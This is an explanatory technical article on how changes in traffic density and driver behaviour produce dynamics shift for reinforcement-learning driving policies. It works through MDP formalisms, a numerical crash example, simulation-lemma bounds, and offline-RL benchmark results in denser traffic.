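# Changes in Transition Dynamics Between Training and Test Traffic in Autonomous Driving

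## How traffic conditions become different decision processes

A driving policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an autonomous vehicle observes to an action such as braking or changing lanes. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning. The policy drives, mostly in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase that reward. The policy therefore becomes suited to the traffic it trained in. If a gap in the next lane usually stayed open for a few seconds during training, the policy will tend to move into such gaps. In heavier traffic, gaps fill up more often, so the same lane change from the same observed situation is more likely to end with another car alongside. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and test a dynamics shift. It can be caused by changes in traffic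 density (vehicles per kilometre of road), road layout or the habits of other drivers.

"Dynamics" has a narrow meaning here. It comes from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning.

### Driving as an MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Its transition dynamics are the probabilities p(s'|s,a) of moving to each next state s' from the present state s after action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what came before.

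Take a concrete case. The ego vehicle, which is the vehicle under the policy's control, travels at 20 metres per second in the right-hand lane. A van 40 metres ahead does 15. The left lane is empty for 80 metres in both directions. Those facts make up the state, and the action is to move left and hold speed. For the reward, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, use a weighted sum of progress, speed and a bonus on arrival:

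r_t = w₁(d_t − d_{t−1}) + w₂v_t + w₃·[goal reached]

Here d_t is the distance covered along the route and v_t is the speed. With half-second time steps, the ego vehicle earns 10w₁ + 20w₂ per step at its present speed. If it stays behind the van, it must soon slow down and earn only 7.5w₁ + 15w₂ per step. So the lane change looks attractive if the left lane stays clear. Whether it stays clear depends entirely on p, not on the reward.

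### Splitting the transition

Several different mechanisms produce the next state. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, split the transition in two, with e for the state of the ego vehicle and n for the state of everything around it:

p(s'|s,a) = p(e'|e,a) · p(n'|n,e)

The surroundings respond to where the ego vehicle is and how fast it moves, and have no direct dependence on the action. This is an assumption, though a fair one over short time steps, since other drivers cannot see the ego vehicle's pedals. (They can see its indicators, but a lit indicator can go into e.)

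For traffic it helps to split the surroundings again, into the other vehicles o and the road m, and to write ψ for the other drivers' habits:

p(s'|s,a) = p(e'|e,a,m) · p(o'|o,e,m,ψ), with m' = m

The road layout appears in both factors, since a kerb limits where the ego vehicle can go and a ramp that ends forces other vehicles to merge. Driver behaviour, written ψ, appears only in the factor for the other vehicles. It includes how closely drivers follow and whether they let others in. In a simulator, ψ may be just a few parameters in a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between them.

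One could also treat the other drivers as players in a game. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that including them in the transition function is mathematically equivalent, at least in theory. This formulation represents both an aggressive taxi driver and a wet road by their effects on what follows an action.

The formula has no separate symbol for density, which appears only as the number of vehicles listed in o. Whether a change in density counts as a change in dynamics therefore depends on how much of the traffic o includes.

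### A family of MDPs

The usual way to describe changing conditions is the contextual MDP, which *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced. Its motivating example is website visitors, who click differently depending on their age, which stays the same during a visit. A contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is a set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all contexts share, and M maps each context to an ordinary MDP. In the general definition, the transition probabilities, the reward and the starting distribution may all vary with the context, which stays fixed during an episode.

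Lin and colleagues adapt this to driving. Their context ω is a condition such as the road type or the traffic density, and only the transition probabilities depend on it. The reward stays the same in every context, as does a safety cost that they add. They then write the shift as

p(·|s,a;ω_train) ≠ p(·|s,a;ω_test)

where the dot stands for the whole distribution over next states. The inequality need not hold everywhere. Two contexts can agree perfectly on what happens on an empty road and differ only at junctions, and a policy that never meets a junction would not notice.

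*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that may cross intersections safely at high speed in light traffic but run a high risk of collision doing the same in dense traffic. The reward function is also fixed here, but it includes the next state and is written r(s,a,s'). The scoring rule is therefore the same in both contexts, while the average score for a given action, Σ p(s'|s,a;ω)·r(s,a,s') over the next states, changes because the likely outcomes differ.

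When there are only a few observable contexts, one can learn a separate model for each, as Hallak and colleagues note. This is not possible for traffic density, which is continuous. A policy trained at 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre will eventually have to handle 14, for which no separate model exists. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) extends the contextual MDP to continuous contexts.

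### Changes that are not this one

Quite a few other things can go wrong when a driving policy leaves its training conditions, and the word "shift" covers most of them.

A change in sensor appearance, such as from fog, low sun or a new camera, alters how the traffic looks but not how it behaves. In Kirk and colleagues' version of the formalism, these changes act on the observation function, which maps the true state to what the policy receives. Li and colleagues note that most work on shifts in autonomous driving concerns perception changes of this kind. A change in reward, such as a new destination, makes different actions worthwhile, but each action still has the same effects as before.

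The ego vehicle's own dynamics can also change. Li and colleagues study a car whose mass or steering response changes while its surroundings behave as before. In the notation above, p(e'|e,a,m) changes and p(o'|o,e,m,ψ) does not. This is still a dynamics shift, since p(s'|s,a) changes, but the cause is inside the car, and an engineer can measure it in an empty car park.

A policy trained on recorded driving will choose different actions from the policy that collected the recordings, whose actions were often mediocre. This mismatch is the difference most easily confused with changed traffic, but Lin and colleagues list it separately from the change of context. It changes which state-action pairs appear in the data, but not the outcome probabilities of each pair. For example, a recording made by timid drivers contains few overtakes, so a policy trained on it may misjudge overtaking even in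 the same traffic.

In practice, these kinds of change occur together. Snow changes both the camera image and the grip of the tyres. A new city has different junctions, drivers and lane markings. If performance drops when an experiment changes the city, the drop alone does not show which of these differences caused it.

### What the state lists

Suppose the state contained every vehicle, every driver's habits and the whole map, and that the road were a closed circle one kilometre long, with 10 cars in training and 40 in testing. Each driver reacts to the car in front according to habits that the state already records, so the same law moves the cars in both cases. The number of cars cannot change during an episode, so the context affects only the starting state. There is therefore no dynamics shift under this description, because p(·|s,a;ω_train) and p(·|s,a;ω_test) are the same function.

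*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version. It assumes that the policy's observations are Markov, meaning that each observation contains everything that affects rewards and transitions. Because the context does not change during an episode, the first observation must already contain whatever part of the context matters. The observations can then be treated as the states of a single MDP, in which the context affects only the distribution of starting states. The paper's running example is a grid of four rooms whose doorways move from one context to the next. The policy receives a picture of the whole grid, so the doorways are visible from the start and one transition law covers every context.

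The agent must now generalise to new starting states, which is no easier. No sequence of actions on a circuit with 10 cars leads to a state with 40. Weltevrede and colleagues call such states unreachable and note that this kind of generalisation can still be hard. A network that has only processed lists of 10 cars may behave unpredictably when given a list of 40.

No real vehicle has such a list anyway. The policies of Lin and colleagues work from the ego vehicle's navigation data, lidar and a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, and beyond the edge of that view there is more traffic. Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, worked out what happens to the transition probabilities in this situation, for traffic lights that observe only their own junction. Let x be the local state, l the history of local states and actions, and u the outside variables that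 touch the local region directly. Then

P(x'|l,a) = Σ_u T(x'|x,u,a) · I(u|l)

where I(u|l) is the probability of u given the history. Everything further away matters only through u, which can be very small. In a simulated grid of four junctions, *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) needs just one kind of outside information for each traffic light: whether a car is about to come in from the incoming lanes.

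Traffic simulators often generate such arrivals with a simple rule. *Traffic flow on realistic road networks with adaptive traffic lights* (2010) divides each lane into cells. At every time step, if the first cell of a lane at the edge of the network is empty, a new vehicle enters it with probability α. Put that rule into the formula, with u equal to 1 if a car enters and 0 if none does, and consider a state in which the first cell is empty:

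p(x'|x,a;ω) = α_ω·T(x'|x,1,a) + (1 − α_ω)·T(x'|x,0,a)

The context now sits inside the transition probabilities. Subtracting the training version from the test version leaves

(α_test − α_train) · [T(x'|x,1,a) − T(x'|x,0,a)]

which is different from zero whenever the entry rates differ and a new car makes a difference to x'. One can even put a size on it. A next state that contains the newcomer is never the same as one that lacks it, so the absolute differences, added up over all next states, come to exactly 2|α_test − α_train|. Hallak and colleagues use this same sum to measure how closely one MDP approximates another.

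(The entry rate and the density are separate quantities, and studies differ in which they vary. The number of cars that pass a point each second is the density times the average speed. Doubling the density therefore doubles the arrivals as long as speeds hold up, and in a jam they do not.)

Whether a change in traffic density is also a change in dynamics depends on both the traffic and how it is described. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which an agent crosses a grid with patches of lava. The state lists the agent's row, its column and whether lava lies within one step. Moving down from the same listed state leads to different next states in different grids, because the lava is in different places. If the state also included the position of the lava, the same transition rule would apply to every grid.

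The inequality from Lin and colleagues, which uses density as its example, therefore makes sense only if s is the limited state that a vehicle can observe. This reading is sensible because a vehicle has to drive using only what it can observe. Suau and colleagues describe a problem that this limited view can cause. A traffic-light controller trained in a small simulator of one junction may do very well there but poorly at the real junction, because the simulated arrivals from the rest of the city were wrong.

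### One MDP with a hidden context

Hallak and colleagues describe a collection of MDPs, while Kirk and colleagues define the contextual MDP as a single, larger process whose state is the pair (s,ω). Both definitions describe the same traffic situation. In the larger process, the policy may or may not observe ω. If it does not, the process is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

To check this, write down the probability of a complete drive τ, with h_t for everything that the policy has observed up to time t:

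P(τ) = Σ_ω p(ω) · p(s_0|ω) · Π_t π(a_t|h_t) · p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t;ω)

The formula can describe drawing an MDP at random and then driving in it. It can also describe drawing ω, the hidden part of the starting state, and then driving in the one large process, where the probability of moving to a different ω is always zero. A given policy produces every drive with the same probability under both readings, so its expected reward is also the same.

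The choice between separate MDPs and a single larger one is mostly about convenience. Hallak and colleagues prefer separate MDPs because there are no transitions between contexts, so little is gained by combining them into one large state space. Their version also doesn't need p(ω), which suits a manufacturer that doesn't know how often its cars will meet each kind of traffic.

The hidden-parameter MDP is a related model that keeps the distribution over contexts but assumes that the agent can't observe the context. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) describes a parameter that is drawn at the start of each task and stays constant until the next, while the reward function stays fixed throughout. One of its examples is cars that handle differently. Because the parameter is constant within a task, inferring it is much easier than inferring the hidden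 state in a general POMDP. The model also assumes that the agent knows when a new task begins. A car driving from a quiet suburb into the morning rush hour isn't told that conditions have changed, so it has to infer this from how other cars behave.

The two-agent version in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) suits driver behaviour well. The next state depends on both agents' actions and on a hidden value z, which in traffic could stand for the other driver's style. If z is constant, the model reduces to an ordinary MDP for each value of z. Unlike the plain contextual MDP, the definition also lets z change during an episode, which would cover a driver who loses patience while waiting to turn.

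The hidden-context reading does make one thing easier to see, which is the value of memory. Three cars cutting in within a minute are evidence about ω, and a policy that remembers them can leave more room. A policy without memory can only respond to an average of the contexts, weighted by how often training put each of them in the situation at hand:

p̄(s'|s,a) = Σ_ω P(ω|s,a) · p(s'|s,a;ω)

If rush hour makes up a tenth of training but half of testing, this average changes even though every context appeared in training.

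### Test contexts inside and outside the training range

How hard a test is depends on where its contexts lie relative to those in training. Kirk and colleagues study zero-shot transfer, in which a policy is used in new contexts without further training in them. In the mildest form, the training and test contexts are separate draws from one distribution. A researcher might generate 200 random traffic scenes for training and fresh ones from the same generator for testing. Weltevrede and colleagues show that even this setting can be difficult, since a policy may rely on incidental features of its training scenes. Moving from a simulator to real roads is a harder test, because no setting of the generator produces the real road.

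A researcher who controls the traffic conditions can draw finer distinctions. Suppose training covers motorways at 5 to 30 vehicles per kilometre, but roundabouts only at 5. Testing on a motorway at 20 is interpolation, because that density is within the training range. Testing on a roundabout at 20 is what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, because training included both roundabouts and that density, but never together. A motorway at 50 and a junction type absent from training are both extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues expect the new junction type to be the hardest case, because road types have no order along which a policy could extend a trend. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values correctly without help, such as built-in prior knowledge or adaptation during the drive.

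The usual measure of failure is the generalisation gap, the average reward in the training contexts minus the average reward in the test contexts. This gap alone is a poor guide when traffic density changes, because even a perfect driver makes slower progress on a crowded road and would show a positive gap when tested in heavier traffic. Hallak and colleagues instead use regret, which compares the learner's reward with what the best policy for that context would have collected. By that standard, a policy trained in light traffic fails in heavy traffic only to the extent that a policy suited to heavy traffic would have done better on the same road.

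## Why a policy learned in light traffic fails in heavy traffic

An invented example with two actions shows how a policy that suits one context fails in another. Once a second, the policy chooses to drive fast, for a reward of 1, or slowly, for a reward of 0.6. During that second, another car enters the lane ahead with probability q. A slow car always has room to brake, but a fast car crashes in 2% of these encounters. A crash ends the episode and gives a reward of −100 instead of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

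The context q is 0.05 in light traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic. The policy can't observe q, and it observes the same state at every second before a crash.

The value of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average. Driving slowly for ever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.95) = 12 in any traffic. For fast driving, let c = 0.02q be the probability of a crash in any one second. With probability 1 − c the car earns 1 and starts the next second where it started this one, so

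V = (1 − c)(1 + γV) − 100c, which gives V = (1 − 101c)/(1 − γ(1 − c))

In light traffic, c is 0.001 and fast driving is worth about 17.6. This is more than 12, so training in light traffic produces a policy that drives fast. In heavy traffic, c is 0.01 and the same policy is worth about −0.2. It crashes after 100 seconds on average, compared with nearly 17 minutes in light traffic.

The generalisation gap is therefore 17.8. Of this, 5.6 comes from the heavier traffic itself, because even the best policy there, slow driving, earns only 12. The other 12.2 is regret from using the learned policy instead of driving slowly.

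### From 0.009 to 17.8

The crash probability per second rose by only 0.009. To see how so small a change costs so much, write the equation for V once for light traffic (L) and once for heavy traffic (H), and subtract:

V_L − V_H = (c_H − c_L)(101 + γV_L) + γ(1 − c_H)(V_L − V_H)

Solving for the difference gives

V_L − V_H = 0.009 × (101 + 16.8)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 1.06/0.0595 = 17.8

The bracket contains everything that a crash costs: the penalty of 100, the reward of 1 that the car doesn't earn in that second, and 16.8 for the driving it would have done afterwards. An extra 0.009 chance of losing 117.8 is an average loss of 1.06 per second, which wipes out the reward for driving fast. The division by 0.0595 adds up this loss over all later seconds, allowing for the discount and for the chance that the car has already crashed. It amounts to multiplying by 16.8. (That this number appears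 twice is a coincidence.)

A similar calculation gives the point at which the better action changes. Driving fast for one second and slowly after that gains 0.4 over driving slowly throughout, if there is no crash. A crash during the fast second reduces the return by 100 + 1 + 11.4 = 112.4, where 11.4 is the discounted value of the slow driving that would have followed. The two options are equally good when c = 0.4/112.4 = 0.0036, or q ≈ 0.18.

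A policy trained at q = 0.15 and tested at q = 0.2 therefore chooses the wrong action. The loss is small, since fast driving is still worth 11.1 there, compared with 12 for the correct action. The loss grows as the traffic moves further from the switching point.

### The simulation lemma

The same subtraction works for MDPs of any size. Take two MDPs with the same rewards r(s,a), all between 0 and R. Suppose that for every state and action the two distributions over next states differ by at most ε in L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences that the previous section used for arrival rates. Let Δ be the largest change in the value of one fixed policy, over all states. Then

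Δ ≤ γ·(ε/2)·R/(1 − γ) + γΔ

The first term covers the next step. At most ε/2 of the probability moves from one outcome to another, and no two outcomes can differ in value by more than R/(1 − γ). The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same step, half the L1 distance times the range of values. The second term covers whatever difference is left from the next state onwards. Solving for Δ gives

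Δ ≤ γεR/(2(1 − γ)²)

This is the simulation lemma, in the form that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives for equal rewards. It is usually used to bound the harm from errors in a learned model of the world, but it also applies when the two MDPs are two kinds of traffic. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it about 26 times larger.

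The invented example must be rewritten before the lemma can be applied, because its reward depends on whether a crash follows. In the rewritten version, every fast second gives a reward of 1, and a crash leads to a wrecked state that gives a reward of −101/0.95 = −106.3 one second later and 0 after that. This leaves all values unchanged. Adding 106.3 to every reward, including the zeros after the wreck, shifts the values in both contexts equally and puts all rewards between 0 and 107.3. With ε = 2 × 0.009 = 0.018, the lemma bounds the change in value by 367.

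The true change is 17.8. The figure of 367 is uninformative because every policy in the example is worth between −100 and 20, so no change can exceed 120.

Most of the excess comes from the range of values. The lemma must cover the worst case, in which the misplaced probability moves from the best possible future to the worst, with a loss of 107.3 every second forever. In the example, a crash incurs a penalty only once. This difference accounts for a factor of about 17.

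A smaller part, a factor of 1.2 here, comes from the way errors add up over time. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual proof lets a further ε of probability go astray at every step, until more has gone astray than exists. A car that has already crashed can't crash again. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε/2)^t, and obtain

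Δ ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the example, the bound is 313. They also prove that no smaller bound can hold for every pair of MDPs, using a case much like the crash. In the first MDP the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, but in the second each step has probability ε/2 of moving it permanently to a state with reward 0.

The correction matters more for larger shifts. At γ = 0.95, the original bound exceeds the largest possible change, R/(1 − γ), once ε passes 0.105. *Theoretical Foundations* cites Lobel and Parr for the claim that the lemma's dependence on the horizon is tight. The claim holds for very small ε, where the original lemma is the best linear approximation, but not for a shift as large as the one from empty roads to rush hour.

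The bound also uses the largest difference over all states and actions, including those the policy never reaches. For a policy that always drives slowly, the bound is still 367, although the policy's value doesn't change. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a second version that averages the error over the data-collecting policy's experience and adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the data-collecting one.

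The L1 distance between two transition distributions ignores how far apart their outcomes are. If a neighbouring car ends up exactly ten centimetres further forward than it did in training, the L1 distance is 2, the maximum, just as it would be if the car had hit the ego vehicle. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability has to move, so ten centimetres counts as a small change. This approach requires smoothness, meaning that small differences between states, including the effect of the policy's reaction to them, must grow by a factor of less than 1/γ per step, or about 1.05 at γ = 0.95. That is hard to satisfy near a collision, where a few centimetres separate a near miss from a crash.

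### Average, worst case and known context

If the developer expects both kinds of traffic, with light traffic on 90% of drives, the best policy depends on what the developer wants from it.

A policy that must always take the same action earns the highest average by driving fast, which gives 0.9 × 17.6 + 0.1 × (−0.2) ≈ 15.8, compared with 12. Training on a mixture of contexts aims for the highest average, as does domain randomisation, which trains a policy in a simulator whose parameters change at random between episodes. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) formalises domain randomisation as a search for the highest average value over MDPs drawn from a set, although its policy can also use its history.

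A policy can have a good average and still crash often in heavy traffic. In the example, slow driving would have the better average only if heavy traffic made up more than 32% of drives. If each training episode runs until the crash, a fast policy survives ten times as long in light traffic, so heavy traffic makes up 10% of the episodes but only about 1% of the driving in the training data.

A developer who cares about the worst case should choose slow driving, which earns 12 whatever the traffic. The formal version is the robust MDP. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces the single distribution over next states with a set P(s,a) of possible ones, and defines the value of a policy as its lowest expected reward over those sets. The best achievable value then satisfies

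V(s) = max_a min_{p∈P(s,a)} Σ p(s')·[r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

In the example, the set for fast driving contains crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, and the minimum value always comes from 0.01. With V = 12, a fast second followed by slow driving is worth 11.3, which is less than 12, so the robust policy stays slow.

In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) note that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. They show that, for suitable sets of possible probabilities, finding a robust policy takes almost no extra computation. However, a robust policy can earn less reward. In the example, driving slowly loses about a third of the reward available in light traffic. The loss was smaller in Iyengar's small numerical tests, where the robust policy at a 95% confidence level earned about 15% less under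 the estimated probabilities, and its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar suggests that this was because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The invented example has just one state in which to be careful, whereas a real car could slow down only at junctions.

The robust equation assumes rectangularity, which lets an imaginary adversary choose a new member of P(s,a) every time the same state and action come up. Traffic could then switch between light and heavy every second, so the last ten minutes would not help predict the next one. Iyengar considers this assumption reasonable for routing through a road network, because conditions may well have changed by the time a vehicle returns to the same junction. It is a poor fit when the context stays fixed for the whole drive. A policy that ignores history has the same worst case against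 a fixed adversary as against a changing one, but Iyengar notes that such policies are in general no longer the best choice when the adversary is fixed.

The third possibility is to give the policy the current context as an input. It then drives fast in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, averaging 0.9 × 17.6 + 0.1 × 12 = 17.1. No policy can do better in this example. In practice, a learning algorithm can make poor use of this information. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with varying body mass. The robot earned less reward during training when its policy received the true mass than when it didn't.

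### Counting cars

A car is not given the value of q, but it can infer it by counting entries. Over 20 seconds it should see about one entry in light traffic and about ten in heavy traffic. Each entry multiplies the odds of heavy traffic by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each second without one multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about a half. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, four entries in 20 seconds leave the probability of heavy traffic at 4%, and five raise it to 42%. If the policy must then choose one speed, driving slowly is better when this probability is above 32%, so the car should drive slowly after five or more entries. A car that watches at low speed for 20 seconds and then applies this rule will misjudge about 0.3% of light drives and 0.6% of heavy ones.

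The watching has a cost as well, which depends on the speed at which the car does it:

| Policy | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Average at 90% light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 17.6 | −0.2 | 15.9 |
| Always slow | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Told the context | 17.6 | 12.0 | 17.1 |
| Slow for 20 seconds, then decide | 14.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Fast for 20 seconds, then decide | 17.6 | 3.4 | 16.2 |

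Watching slowly loses almost nothing in heavy traffic and gains 2 in light traffic, so it suits a developer who worries about the worst case but finds permanent slow driving wasteful. Watching at speed gives a better average than any single action, but in heavy traffic the car has an 18% chance of crashing within the 20 seconds. Twenty seconds is longer than necessary. A car that drives fast for five seconds, then slows down for good if it has seen two or more entries, averages 16.5. The best policy would reconsider every second and average between 16.5 and 17.1.

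All of these gains come from remembering two numbers, the seconds elapsed and the cars counted. These are enough because entries are independent here. In real traffic, cars arrive in bunches behind a traffic light, so 20 seconds of observation would usually contain less information than it does here.

### Memory and the epistemic POMDP

In the counting example, the developer knew both contexts and how often each occurs. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that a policy should still use memory when the developer lacks that knowledge, even if the state is fully visible. Training on a limited set of contexts leaves the dynamics in other contexts uncertain, so many MDPs are consistent with the training experience, and a Bayesian would assign each of them a probability. At test time the policy faces one of these MDPs for a whole episode without observing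 which, just as it can't observe q in the example. The paper calls this problem the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than poor sensors.

If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected reward at test time provably equals its expected reward in this POMDP. The best policy at test time is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, and in general that policy uses its history.

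"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" demonstrates the problem with small pictures of clothing. The policy guesses what each item is until it gets it right, losing one point for every wrong guess. A standard algorithm learns one answer per picture, which works perfectly in training. On a new picture, if that answer is wrong, the policy keeps repeating it. A policy that never repeats a wrong guess gets the same training score and does much better on new pictures. A policy that always drives fast makes the same mistake in heavy traffic, because it doesn't adjust no matter how many cars cut in.

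The best test policy may even take actions that are suboptimal in every MDP that could be the true one. The driving example could include a third action that earns a little less than slow driving but gives a clear view of the traffic ahead. A driver who didn't know q might well use it for a second to check the traffic, though a driver who knew q never would.

Training in light traffic alone won't produce any of this, however much memory the network has, because slowing down was never worthwhile there, whatever the network had observed. Chen and colleagues accordingly treat both memory and varied training contexts as essential to their guarantees. Ghosh and colleagues approximated variety by training four policies on different resamples of the training levels and penalizing each one for disagreeing with the combined policy. On four video games with 200 training levels each, this method beat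 a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth, although the policies had no memory.

More recent evidence comes from policies that do have memory. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares the average-case and worst-case approaches on a choice between two slot machines. The training data covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently cautious worst-case agent never tries the second. The Bayesian agent, which takes the average-case approach, tries it briefly and keeps whichever machine is better, so it loses slightly if the second is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Scaled up to 33 standard datasets, the Bayesian method was competitive with the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven.

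A mistake on the road can end the drive, while a bad pull on a slot machine wastes only one turn. In proving their guarantees, Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited average time, and they show that without this assumption domain randomisation can fail as badly as any policy could. A crash violates the assumption because the car can't return to its earlier states. The problem is less severe in the example because a slow car sees as many entries as a fast one, so it can learn about the traffic without taking the risk of driving fast.

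Counting the cars that enter also misses changes in how abruptly they enter. Suppose cars still enter once every 20 seconds, as in light traffic, but so abruptly that a fast car crashes in 20% of encounters instead of 2%. The crash probability is again 0.01 per second, and fast driving is again worth −0.2. The count stays at about one, so the policy still drives fast.

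## Offline-trained policies tested in denser traffic

The counting car needed training in both kinds of traffic, but a developer may have recordings of only one. In a 2024 journal paper, Lin and colleagues tested this case by comparing their method, FUSION, with seven others in traffic 1.5 times as dense as the traffic in their recordings.

### Learning from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps (s, a, r, s'). The policy takes no actions during training, so it can't crash. The simplest alternative is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so the policy can drive better than the drivers it learned from. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compared the two on real driving data from Waymo. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement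 learning method, produced a more robust policy than the best behaviour-cloned one, whose small errors accumulate over a drive.

Most offline methods train a critic Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. For every recorded step, training pushes the critic towards

Q(s,a) = r + γ·Q(s',a')

where a' is the action that the policy would take next. The recordings may contain nothing like a', in which case Q(s',a') is a guess, and a policy that looks for high values will find the guesses that are too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several remedies. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) keeps the policy close to recorded actions, and CQL lowers the estimated value of unrecorded ones.

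These remedies don't help when the traffic changes. Every recorded s' came from p(s'|s,a;ω_train), so the critic estimates the value of driving in the recorded traffic. If the recordings for the invented example came from light traffic and contained plenty of fast and slow driving, the critic could learn the value of each exactly, and the policy would still drive fast in heavy traffic. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes the same problem for robots, where new dynamics change the future rewards even of familiar actions in familiar states.

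### The cost limit

Lin and colleagues add a safety cost c(s,a) to the contextual MDP and call the result a constrained contextual MDP. In a context ω, the policy should

maximise J_r(π,ω) subject to J_c(π,ω) ≤ κ

where J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of an episode, and κ is the limit. With a separate limit, the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress a crash is worth. In the experiments the cost of one step is

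c_t = [collision] + [off the road] + 0.02·max(0, v_t − 40)

with the speed v_t in kilometres per hour. A collision or a departure from the road also ends the episode.

A common way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty with a Lagrangian. Training maximises J_r − λ(J_c − κ) and raises the penalty weight λ while the estimated cost J_c exceeds the limit κ. Offline, that estimate comes from the recordings, so λ is tuned to the recorded traffic. In the invented example, suppose each crash adds one unit of cost and an episode lasts up to 100 seconds. Fast driving then has an expected cost of 0.095 per episode in light traffic and 0.63 in heavy traffic. A limit of 0.1 allows fast driving during training, but the resulting policy's cost in heavy traffic is about six times the limit.

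Lin and colleagues set the cost limit κ to 1 for the offline reinforcement learning baselines. They point out that an episode with a cost below 1 contains no collision and no departure from the road. However, an average cost within the limit does not rule these out, because a policy that crashes in every episode but never speeds has an average cost of 1.

### Results in denser traffic

The recordings came from rule-based drivers following the Intelligent Driver Model, with varied acceleration and braking settings to make some more aggressive than others. They included 2,000 trajectories on six road configurations, with over 400,000 time steps in total.

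Lin and colleagues then ran two tests in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles maps from blocks such as curves and roundabouts. In the first, which they call policy mismatch, the main difficulty is that the recorded drivers were imperfect and often unsafe. In the second, which they call dynamics mismatch, traffic is 1.5 times denser than in training and the maps use different types of blocks. An episode is a success if the car reaches its destination within 1,000 steps without colliding or leaving the road.

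Four baselines are imitation methods. Safe BC clones only the safe recordings, BNN uses an ensemble of networks to estimate uncertainty, and ICIL and GSA learn simplified descriptions of the state. The other three are offline reinforcement learning methods. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrangian to methods that keep the policy close to the data, and CPQ penalises unsafe actions. The expert in the last row is the policy that supplied the recordings. Each cell gives the policy-mismatch result, then the dynamics-mismatch result.

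| Method | Reward | Safety cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe BC | 106 → 81 | 12.79 → 9.44 | 0.47 → 0.12 |
| ICIL | 123 → 88 | 11.07 → 7.29 | 0.76 → 0.32 |
| BNN | 119 → 113 | 4.46 → 19.16 | 0.74 → 0.59 |
| GSA | 90 → 102 | 13.18 → 11.88 | 0.34 → 0.03 |
| BEAR-Lag | 110 → 113 | 4.46 → 7.86 | 0.72 → 0.32 |
| BCQ-Lag | 111 → 123 | 0.89 → 6.22 | 0.79 → 0.39 |
| CPQ | 9 → 7 | 1.05 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
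| FUSION | 140 → 117 | 0.52 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| Expert | 131 → 130 | 16.02 → 17.58 | 0.81 → 0.72 |

BCQ-Lag earned more reward in the denser traffic, but its success rate halved and its cost rose sevenfold. It had the highest reward of any learned policy in the second test, ahead of FUSION, even though it failed in 61% of episodes.

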